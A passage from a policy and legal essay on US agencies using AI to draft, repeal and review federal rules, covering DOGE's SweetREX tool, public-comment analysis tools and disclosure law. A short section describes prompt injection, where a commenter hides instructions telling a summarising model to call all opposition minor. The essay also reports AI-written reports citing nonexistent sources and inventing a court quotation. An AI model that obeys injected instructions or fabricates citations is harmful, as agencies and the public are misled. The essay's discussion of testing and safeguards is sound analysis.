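Cutting 30 hours to 1.2 would save 96%. The 93% figure fits a cut from 36 hours to 2.4. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* also gives those two numbers, but for comment analysis alone. Both starting figures look far too low. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly.

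*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, reports that DOGE allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. In HUD's version of the slides, the 12 minutes are for comments and another 30 are for drafting, and neither is enough time to do much more than skim.

The mass repeal did not happen on schedule. When the Post published its story, a White House spokesman said that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit". Some months later, Ascher and Lewis noted that the large number of repeals expected had not reached OIRA. DOGE has since disbanded (Aida, *Ticking the Boxes*). The administration's 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. That is far below DOGE's figure of 100,000, though the totals are not strictly comparable, because DOGE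 may have been counting individual sections and one rule can repeal many of those.

A staff shortage caused part of the delay. Someone involved in the effort told the Post that agencies lacked the people and time to write the repeal notices, partly because DOGE had driven out so many employees. The shortage helps explain the appeal of a drafting tool, but it also leaves fewer people to check what the tool writes.

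### SweetREX at the housing department

DOGE tried the tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the spring of 2025. It became known as SweetREX, after its creator Christopher Sweet, who was a third-year economics undergraduate, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*. It ran mainly on Gemini. In emails of May and June 2025, Langmack (2025) sent HUD colleagues the results as spreadsheets, with one regulatory section in each row. HUD's slides and reviewer guide set out the process:

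1. The software fetches the statutes that a regulation cites as its authority. The model receives them along with the regulation and a prompt of more than 8,000 words, which includes nine criteria for elimination.
2. The model marks each section as required by statute or not, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it.
3. Policy staff enter "agree", "disagree" or "exclude" in each row, and lawyers review the spreadsheet.
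4. The software produces a marked-up regulation, a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage and is meant for changes that hardly anyone would oppose. Lawyers edit these drafts.
5. After the comment period, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and a draft arrives by email within minutes.

The nine criteria went well beyond what statutes require. According to the guide, they derived from the *Loper Bright* decision and an executive order, but three of them asked the model for "high-level" policy judgments about costs, innovation and burdens on business. An agency head should make those judgments. Two other criteria together narrowed what could be kept, because a section could be deleted either for going beyond the statute or for merely restating it.

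Reviewers were to treat elimination as "the default case". The guide asked for three or four sentences from anyone who wanted to keep a section against the model's advice, and about one sentence from anyone who wanted to delete a section against its advice. An administration is entitled to prefer fewer rules, so this tilt is not improper in itself, but it affects which errors survive. If the model wrongly marks a section as having no basis in statute, it is deleted unless a reviewer notices the error and argues for keeping it in writing. One HUD employee told the Post that the model had made such mistakes, misreading regulatory language that was within the statute. DOGE boasted of decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, which is more than 100 per working day.

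The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* offers a more favourable reading, pointing out that DOGE repeatedly stressed the role of agency policy staff and attorneys. The guide let them overrule the model on any row, and lawyers had to edit the documents before anything went to OIRA. This gave them real control on paper, but how much they had in practice depends on how long each reviewer had for each row.

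It is unclear whether any of this changed a regulation. HUD told the Post that it had made no final decisions on using AI to cut rules. In May 2026, FedScoop reported that a person familiar with the documents could not tell from them, or from the Federal Register, whether SweetREX had led to a rule or a repeal. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and Skerry, in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, could not establish whether HUD had deployed it. DOGE also claimed that its tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Post could not confirm this and the bureau did not answer the newspaper's questions.

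### Gemini at the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department's plan covers rule-writing in general, not just repeals. In January 2026 its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, he also said that the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones. The presenter at the December demonstration had estimated the model's share of the work at 80% to 90%.

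The 20 minutes cover only the model's part. People have to settle everything the model cannot in the rest of the 30 days, including whether brakes are the problem, which remedy to choose and what evidence supports the 10%. A month seems feasible for a technical correction but far too short for a new brake standard with a serious cost estimate.

OIRA may also catch fewer mistakes, at least in repeals, because it shortened its review deadlines in October 2025. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) predicted that analytical rigour would suffer, though early data showed only slightly shorter reviews.

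A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. This is probably the closest thing to a confirmed AI-drafted federal rule. Published ones may well exist undetected, since a competent editor can remove any trace of the model, and Aida thinks even heavy use could go unnoticed.

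Some of this may be salesmanship. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule-writing, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one attributed the claim to marketing. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

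### Clearing out obsolete rules

Other governments and agencies have used AI for the simpler task of cleaning up existing rules. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used an AI tool to find archaic language and defunct provisions in its rules. Ohio used one to clean up its state code under Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor and now a US senator. Husted estimates that the tool helps to save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade, Government Executive reported. The estimate comes from the programme's own champion, and 58,000 hours over ten years is only about three full-time jobs. In March 2025 Husted introduced a bill under which an AI system would look for redundant or outdated federal rules every year, and officials would decide quickly whether to repeal them.

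Obsolete provisions are a good target for a language model because its suggestions are easy to check. If the model flags a rule about a programme that closed in 1994, an official can confirm the closure and see whether anything else refers to the rule. It can take a lawyer days to determine whether a rule still in use has an adequate basis in statute, which is the task SweetREX is used for.

### Whether writing is part of deciding

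Officials have good reason to draft rules with AI. They generally have to write a new rule to get rid of an old one, which typically takes a year. Aida makes the usual argument that if software does the tedious parts, staff can spend more time on substance, and rules can keep up with the industries they govern. This applies equally to a government that wants more regulation, since a future administration that wanted to rebuild what this one has cut would have a lot to write and fewer people to write it.

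The main reply is that officials work out what they think partly by writing it down. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work at OIRA, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Aida describes how this might happen. An official who has to write out a rule's defence may discover that it does not hold up. A junior employee ordered to rebut every critic may develop qualms halfway through. A model with the same orders is much less likely to object, so the manager may never hear about the problem.

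Critics of the current process answer that agencies become attached to a proposal long before they finish writing it up, so writing it changes few minds. Aida accepts that this may be true, though the evidence is unclear, and thinks AI could make the problem worse.

Dooling's point seems strongest when the reasons are first written down. An official who has already worked out why the brakes should change and written a page of notes probably loses little by having a model expand them, but one who asks the model for the reasons and then edits its answer may never have had a reason for the change. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that merely proofreading a model's draft may not satisfy an agency's legal duty to reason for itself, but concedes that no court has tested this. Former officials have also warned that courts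 may overturn AI-assisted rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Jordan Ascher proposes a practical test in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. An agency should not use a model's output if verifying it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch, or more. If staff need W hours to do a task themselves and V hours to verify the model's version properly, the model is worth using only when V is well below W. (It has to be well below because staff also spend time fixing the errors they find.)

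V tends to be small for checking whether something the model wrote is right, and large for checking whether it left anything out. Checking a corrected cross-reference takes seconds, but checking a sentence such as "no study has found that the new brakes wear out faster" means searching the literature again. The test is sensible for work that the model replaces but too strict for work that it adds to. If engineers have done their own literature search and a model then finds two studies they missed, the rule is better even though the agency has saved no time.

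Ascher would also match the amount of review to the harm a mistake could do, and would have senior staff check anything that shapes the substance of a rule.

A preamble is hard to check because it contains so many facts. If it has 300 factual citations and a reviewer has 12 minutes, the reviewer can spend 2.4 seconds on each citation, which is not enough to open the source. If 1% of the citations are false, the preamble contains three false ones on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 430 for the preamble to have an even chance of containing no false citations.

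Spot checks do not solve this, because a reviewer who carefully checks 30 of the 300 citations will miss all three false ones about 73% of the time. Sampling is useful for estimating a model's error rate, but it is a poor way to find the particular errors that an opponent will find later. Checking all 300 citations at five minutes each would take 25 hours, while DOGE estimates that staff could draft the whole proposal without AI in 10 hours. That estimate is surely too low, and human authors also get citations wrong, but someone who writes from the sources has at least opened them.

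Errors of this kind have already appeared in official documents. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again commission. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 cited sources did not exist, a slightly higher rate than the 1% in the example. An epidemiologist listed as an author of one of the papers had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web links contained a marker typical of OpenAI's software.

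The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's federal employment department about the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The report was not a rule, but agencies cite reports like it in the preambles to their rules, so an invented study can reach a rule through a real source.

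Software can easily confirm that a cited work exists, so an agency has little excuse for not running that check. It is harder to check whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. A second model can flag doubtful cases, but a person still has to read them.

Ascher therefore argues that an agency should generate no more than its staff can review. By January 2026 the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that in October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. By Ascher's standard, agencies with such cuts should draft less with AI than they could have when fully staffed.

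## Reading and answering public comments with AI

The APA lets an agency adopt a proposed rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented" in public comments, and courts also require the agency to answer significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if, assuming it is correct, it would give the agency a reason to change the rule.

The agency does not have to agree with anyone or follow the majority. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that nothing in the APA requires it to weigh the number of comments. A single engineer's letter showing that a required test cannot work may force the agency to start again, while ten thousand copies of "I oppose this rule" may need one sentence in reply. Comment tools therefore have to find a few unusual letters in a large pile, which is harder than measuring what most people said.

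### What courts expect

Agency heads can leave most of the reading to others. When the Interstate Commerce Commission let trucking firms allocate more of their handling costs to small shipments, shippers complained in court that one bureau had kept critical staff evaluations from the commissioners. Judge McGowan (1984), of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that staff may study the record in detail for the commissioners, but that comments must reach them "in at least summary form". The court also warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments.

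The commission won because it had publicly acknowledged that most comments criticised its study and had answered each concern in its final decision. Ascher and Lewis concede that the limits of the warning are still unclear, but they see a risk that an agency would cross them by approving a language model's analysis of the comments without independent review. That seems right, because a summary that hides the main objection misleads a commissioner equally whether a person or a program wrote it.

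In the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the agency (EPA) had seen the objection but failed to answer it. EPA had proposed one plan to cut ozone-forming emissions in 23 states. It chose the required controls by finding the point beyond which further spending across those states would do little for air quality. Commenters warned that if some states dropped out, EPA would have to redo that assessment. In the final rule, EPA said only that the plan would continue in whichever states remained. Litigation then removed 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions that EPA had planned to address.

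The justices voted 5–4 to block enforcement while the case continued, because EPA had probably acted arbitrarily. EPA's provision for states dropping out showed that it knew of the concern, but the Court wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA published a fuller explanation after the oral argument, too late for the Court to consider it.

The four dissenters thought the commenters had not properly raised the point. They read one important comment as a complaint about the order in which EPA had issued its proposals. An AI tool that sorts comments could easily file the objection under "timing" too.

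### How a comment gets lost

Before AI tools existed, contractors sorted comments by hand, which in Britain took months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. A modern tool does the same work by removing duplicates, grouping comments by topic, summarising each group and drafting replies.

Suppose the transport agency has proposed its rule on new truck brakes, and one fleet mechanic comments that the brakes' air lines freeze below −30°C. The mechanic makes this point in 40 words added to a trade association's 400-word form letter about costs, and nobody else mentions it. If the mechanic is right, the agency's estimate of prevented crashes is wrong for the coldest states.

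The first danger is in removing duplicates. The mechanic's letter is 440 words long, and 400 of those words, or 91%, are also in the form letter. Software that merges letters more than 90% alike will count the mechanic's letter as another copy of the form letter. This is easy to prevent, since the software can also list what each near-copy adds to the original.

Grouping comments by theme is harder. Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, looks for common themes in all the answers to a question, condenses them into a shorter list, and uses a language model to assign themes from that list to each answer. The tool described in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) goes through the answers several times in shuffled order and merges the themes it finds. It then assigns a theme to an answer only if most of its model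 runs agree. Either method could absorb a comment about frozen air lines into a broader theme such as "maintenance costs". The department's tool also searches separately for rare themes with high policy relevance, which it calls "golden insights", and an American agency would need something similar.

The summary might then read, "Some commenters raised maintenance costs in cold climates." The draft reply would be that the agency's cost estimate already includes maintenance. Both sentences are accurate, but they leave out the mechanic's objection. EPA's reply in the ozone case had the same defect, and a language model can produce hundreds of such replies.

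The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) reports that participants at a 2023 event discussed letting AI sort and summarise comments while people evaluate their substance. This works only if those people see the original comments, because they cannot evaluate a point that the summary leaves out.

Officials could also use AI to exclude comments deliberately. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told a panel covered by Government Executive that officials could instruct a model to ignore any comment mentioning race or gender. Human sorters are more likely than a model to object to such an instruction.

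### What American agencies use

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to a Bloomberg report of August 2026 summarised by SEJ. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sentiment has little to do with an agency's legal duty to respond to significant comments, because a supporter can point out a fatal error in the rule and an opponent may give no argument against it.

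EPA's plans are closer to what the law requires than DOGE's, which allowed a hundredth of a second of review per comment. One of EPA's regional offices is piloting generative AI that summarises comments and drafts responses, according to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). A second tool, not yet deployed as of April 2026, would pick out "substantive material" from comments on proposed rules. EPA does not class either use as high-impact, and says the pilot's output is not the principal basis for its decisions. Ascher and Lewis note that EPA also says comment processing still requires human supervision throughout.

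### What the British evaluations measured

Britain has published much more about accuracy. Its evaluations mostly report an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the tool's labels that a human reviewer accepts and recall (R) is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. If a reviewer labels a response with themes A, B and C and the tool labels it with only A and B, then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the F1 scores over all the responses.

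*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. In a larger study with the same main title (Incubator for AI, 2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits.

| Evaluation | How reviewers worked | F1, tool against reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Makinson and colleagues, cosmetic procedures | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 |
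| Incubator for AI, disability benefits | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.816 |
| Department for Transport, independent test | Labelled without seeing the tool's output | 0.75 |
| Department for Transport, live use | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 |

These are good results, especially since people often disagree about the same task. In the benefits study, two reviewers scored only 0.710 against each other. But the scores based on corrected labels are probably too high, because a reviewer who clicks "save" without reading gives the tool a perfect score. The transport department got a lower score when its reviewers worked independently, although it used different data for the two tests.

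The AI tool Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for around £240. According to Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*, Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool because it counted as agreeing if it matched either group, so a tool that copied one group's answers would have scored 100%.

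These averages reveal little about the mechanic. If the tool mislabels one of the 70,738 responses in the main part of the benefits study, the average falls by at most 0.000014. The evaluators also tested whether the tool ranked themes in the same order as the reviewers, but they left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. This makes sense for their purpose of identifying the main messages of a consultation, but an American agency has to answer a significant point even if only one person makes it.

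The Scottish study gives the clearest evidence on unusual comments. Both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it made a point that wasn't in the list of themes. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way to mark general hostility, and the reviewers later felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of the responses they labeled "Other". If so, Consult had identified many of the unusual points, and they were lost when Consult and the officials shortened the list.

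In the benefits study, Consult could not mark a response as fitting no listed theme. Reviewers could, and did so for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200. The evaluators took the low figure as reassurance that they had missed no common theme. An American agency should read such responses first.

The transport department's tool found 75% of the themes that human analysts had identified independently, with results ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. In live use it found 90% of the rare themes that officials eventually approved, but the officials had started from the tool's own list. The department did not separately test how well the tool found rare themes that analysts had identified independently. It also sized the human check to catch main themes, so the check could easily miss a rare one.

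Sorting comments by hand can also miss rare points. Analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the department's guidance suggests using 100 to 200 responses. A point that one person makes among 20,000 has at most a 1% chance of being in such a sample, though someone might still notice it later when reading the rest and tell a supervisor. A good AI tool improves on this by reading every comment at the start, provided it can also pass on points that fit no category.

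### Fake and machine-written comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general traced over 8.5 million of them to a campaign led by broadband companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*. Firms hired by the companies submitted many of these under real people's names without their consent. On the other side, one computer science student submitted more than 7 million comments under invented names. The investigation found at least 18 million fake comments in all, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center reports. The FCC had left itself vulnerable by accepting suspected spam and resisting CAPTCHA tests, which try to tell people from bots.

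Crude fakes like these waste time but rarely mislead anyone, because staff look for information, not votes. Brookings' 2023 essay *Robotic rulemaking* explains why language models could change that. A campaign can now word one argument in thousands of ways, so software no longer recognises the copies, and it can add plausible data to each one. Staff who cannot tell real evidence from invented might start to discount all comments, which would hurt honest commenters most. Models have since become much better at this kind of writing.

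The best-documented trick involving public comments in 2026 did not require AI. The comment form on Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land-management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. The false total misled the public about the scale of the opposition, though it did not change what the agency had to answer.

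Regulations.gov already uses CAPTCHA tests and limits automated submissions to 500 an hour, according to Brookings. That makes another surge of 22 million comments unlikely. A campaign could still post 20,000 varied comments in 40 hours without exceeding the limit.

Stricter remedies have drawbacks. Bridget Dooling told Nextgov/FCW that some people would not comment if agencies verified their identities. Software that detects machine-written text is unreliable, and it is also irrelevant, because the APA requires only that a person submit the comment. If the mechanic had used a chatbot to describe the frozen air lines, the agency would still have to address them. A better safeguard is to check the facts in any comment that could change the rule, whoever or whatever wrote it. For the brakes, that means asking for maintenance records or testing a truck in a cold chamber.

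Comment tools are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a commenter hides instructions to the model in a submission, such as an order to describe all opposition as minor. The Department for Transport is testing its tool against malicious responses of this kind. American agencies should do the same before they let a model summarise text that anyone can submit.

### Looking for the comments a tool missed

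Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments. Its tool flags 1,000 as possibly significant, and staff read all of those. The tool has missed two significant comments among the other 19,000, and the agency hopes to discover this by reading a random sample of the unflagged comments.

If staff read a fraction f of the 19,000 comments, the chance of missing both is about (1 − f)². For a 95% chance of finding at least one, (1 − f)² must equal 0.05, so f is about 0.78. Staff would have to read about 14,750 comments, which would take nearly 500 hours at two minutes each. For a 95% chance of finding both, they would have to read more than 97% of the comments.

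A more realistic check of 1,000 comments would find at least one of the two only about 10% of the time. Staff also would not know how many the tool had missed. If they read 1,000 comments and found none that it had missed, they could be 95% confident only that the total missed was fewer than about 55.

Reading selectively works better. Staff can start with comments that fit no theme, comments with technical attachments, and form letters with added text. The model's confidence may not help much in choosing what to read. The Department for Transport found that its model's internal probabilities were close to 100% for almost every label, including labels that reviewers thought were wrong. The department suggests looking instead for responses that the model labels differently on repeated runs.

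The agency still needs to know how often the tool misses significant comments before relying on it. It can find out by running the tool on past dockets in which people have already identified those comments. The agency's published responses show which points it thought worth answering, and court decisions identify some others that it should have answered. The ozone docket would be an excellent test case.

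Old dockets have a serious weakness as tests because the comments and the agency's answers have been online for years, and a model may have seen both in training. Testers should therefore include dockets newer than the model's training data and add some invented objections, hiding a few in form letters.

The test also has to be large. A tool that finds all 60 of 60 known significant comments could still have a miss rate of up to 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would miss an average of two in a docket with 40 significant comments, as in the example. To show a miss rate below 1%, the tool would have to find about 300 out of 300. Most agencies couldn't collect that many from their own recent dockets, so they would probably have to pool their comments. They would also have to repeat the test after each change of model, since the Department for Transport had to rewrite and re-evaluate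 its prompts every time it upgraded.

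## Recording and disclosing the use of AI

Outsiders can challenge an agency's use of AI only if they know about it. A forthcoming article by Bridget Dooling, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), argues that they usually don't know, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text. Rodriguez (2025), in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, reported similar complaints from attorneys who had tried to learn why, how and when environmental agencies use these tools.

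Public documents give only general information. SEJ reports that the Transportation Department's AI use plans mention comment sorting. But a trucking company could not learn from those plans whether a model wrote the preamble to the new brake rule.

Detection software would not help much. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 preambles, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 that people wrote. It would flag 90 machine-written preambles and 45 human ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong. The best clues tend to be left by accident, such as the OpenAI marker in the web links of the White House's report on children's health.

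### Why courts rarely look behind a rule

Under the presumption of regularity, judges start by assuming that officials did their duties properly. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of the process it followed, the record it relied on and its reasons. Undisclosed AI use could make any part of that account untrue. Kranz adds that the presumption has come under scrutiny as courts question the federal government's stated rationales.

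The *Morgan* cases, four Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941, protect an official's private reasoning. The dispute was over the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture set for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence personally, though subordinates could sift it first. The agents' lawyers later questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court ruled that he should never have been questioned about this. An official who signs a draft without reading it probably violates the 1936 decision, but the 1941 decision makes the violation very hard to prove.

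*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows some exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis, although a statute barred federal money for such a road if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He gave no formal explanation when he approved it, and the government's lawyers later offered affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected the affidavits and sent the case back for review on the full record. It said the judge could question the officials involved if the record did not explain the decision. But if an agency did explain itself when it acted, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials can be questioned.

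Challengers to a rule usually face that stricter test because the agency has published a preamble. A language model therefore helps an agency both by writing the explanation and by making it harder for anyone to ask where the explanation came from. Using AI is not in itself bad faith. A challenger would need evidence of something worse, such as an official's false statement about how the agency reached its decision, and would need to find it before getting access to most internal documents.

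Courts sometimes find enough evidence to conclude that an agency's stated reason was not its real one. In the 2019 census case, internal documents and testimony showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided to add a citizenship question before looking for a reason to do so.

### What the law already makes agencies disclose

Agencies have much less protection when they hide the technical basis of a rule. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), EPA had based dust limits for new cement plants on tests whose details it released only after adopting the limits. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce heating and salting requirements for smoked whitefish. The Food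 and Drug Administration had not shown commenters the scientific studies behind the requirements, so nobody outside the agency could criticise those studies.

Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies may already have a duty to disclose some uses of AI. Courts require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use. Ascher and Lewis want an agency to explain how it chose and prompted an LLM, how it validated the outputs, and why it considers them reliable.

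This seems right when the model produces evidence. Suppose the transport agency has a model read 3,000 inspection reports and count the trucks with faulty brakes. The count might be 900 if the prompt asks for "any brake problem", but only 300 if it asks for faults serious enough to take a truck off the road. The prompt in effect defines what the agency measured, so a commenter can't assess the count without it. The agency should also release the model's version and its answer for each report, since the count may vary between versions and runs.

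The argument is weaker for drafting. An official who asks a model for objections to a proposal could ask an aide the same thing, and the law mostly keeps conversations with aides private. Ascher concedes that the duty may not reach every use. Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude, writing on the Notice & Comment blog, likewise want courts to examine the underlying model more closely as its role becomes more substantive, and worry less about summaries and searches that an expert can check.

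| What the model did | Argument for disclosure under current law | What the agency should release |
|---|---|---|
| Produced data or estimates behind the rule | Strong | Prompt, version, outputs and tests |
| Recommended which provisions to repeal | Strong if the agency cites the recommendation, otherwise uncertain | Criteria, prompt and recommendations |
| Sorted or summarised comments | Moderate if the agency publishes the resulting counts, otherwise weak | Method and error rates |
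| Drafted or edited the preamble | Weak | Perhaps a statement that it did so |

Courts could also narrow the duty itself. Section 553 of the APA does not expressly require agencies to publish their data; judges inferred that duty from the requirement to let the public comment. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 2008 that *Portland Cement* had no proper basis in the statute's text. Academic critics object to such judge-made rules on other grounds; Kovacs (2018), in *Rules About Rulemaking and the Rise of the Unitary Executive*, counts them among the causes of the growth in presidential control over agencies. A challenger would therefore do better to describe a prompt as undisclosed data, which existing cases cover, than to ask a court for a new duty to disclose the use of AI.

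### Staff, contractors and models

An agency could object to disclosing its use of AI because it has never disclosed who writes its rules. The public seldom learns which staff members worked on a rule or whether an interest group supplied some of the wording. Contractors can draft rules too, and no one labels the parts they write. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on contractors creates conflicts of interest and may erode an agency's own ability to make rules.

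Dooling argues, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that this secrecy may have been acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing, but that contractors weakened that assumption and AI "undermines it completely". The claim about AI seems too strong, since an agency can still control what a model writes if it sets the terms and checks the result. But outsiders now have less reason to assume that the agency was in control.

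In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling goes further and argues that officials with a duty to give reasons may not outsource the writing, even if they edit the draft. Cabinet secretaries need not write rules personally, because a rule is the work of the whole agency, but Dooling treats an AI system as outside the agency. Courts that accepted this argument would also have to reject preambles drafted by contractors.

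The objection applies mainly to disclosing authorship, and hardly at all to disclosing method. Nobody needs to know which economist ran a regression, but the agency still has to publish the regression. The brake count is also a matter of method, and a commenter who asks for the prompt wants to know how the count was produced, not who typed the prompt.

Which model an agency uses can matter too. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the panel covered by Government Executive that officials might use Grok, which critics say reflects the opinions of its creator, Elon Musk. Commenters can't test a model for bias if they don't know which one the agency used.

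### How a challenger can force the issue

The easiest way to find out how an agency used AI in a proposed rule is to ask during the comment period. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did this when the Office of Personnel Management proposed making it easier to fire certain career officials. It asked eleven questions, including what product the agency used, how it bought and tuned the product, what the prompts and outputs were, how staff used and checked the outputs, and whether anyone outside the agency was involved.

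Ascher points out that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a serious legal argument for disclosure. The agency can answer the commenter's questions or explain why it will not. If it ignores them, the challenger has another ground for a lawsuit, and if it answers falsely, the challenger may eventually be able to show the bad faith that *Overton Park* requires. Commenters should also ask about planned uses of AI, because the agency will draft its responses and the final preamble after the comment period closes.

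Anyone can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies are supposed to respond within 20 working days but often take much longer. Skerry describes two lawsuits from October 2025 over such requests. The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Education Department, which it suspects of using AI to review and answer comments. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies for records about SweetREX and other AI used for deregulation. That case was still unresolved in May 2026, months after the comment period on a typical proposal would have closed.

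The act also lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, including drafts. The Supreme Court applied that exemption in 2021 to draft opinions from two wildlife agencies, and a government lawyer would surely liken a model's draft preamble to those opinions. The exemption generally does not cover purely factual material, so a request for the model's count of faulty brakes is more likely to succeed than one for its suggested arguments. A request should name the record types it seeks, such as saved prompts, output files, test results and contracts, because a search for documents "about AI" may miss a model-generated spreadsheet.

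Once in court, a challenger can ask the judge to make the agency complete the administrative record. If the agency head relied on a model-generated table, the table was before the agency and belongs in the record, even if the agency left it out. *Overton Park* makes it harder to get testimony or other documents through discovery. In the humanities grants case, discovery exposed the prompt, but the grantees already knew they had lost their money and had other grounds to sue. Someone who objects to a rule can likewise challenge it on ordinary grounds, such as a missing study, and may learn during the case that the agency used AI.

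### Bills and recommendations

No federal statute specifically requires an agency to disclose the AI it used for a particular rule. The REAL Act, sponsored by Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, would come closest. The bill would require federal officials to disclose any AI-generated or AI-altered content in their publications, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). It had been introduced but had not advanced as of February 2026. Even if the bill covers preambles, the disclosures might show that a model wrote a paragraph but not that a model produced a figure the rule relies on, such as the count of brakes.

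An earlier bill, the Transparent Automated Governance Act, would have required agencies to notify people who were dealing with an AI system or whose well-being an automated decision affected, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024). This would have helped benefit claimants more than people commenting on rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

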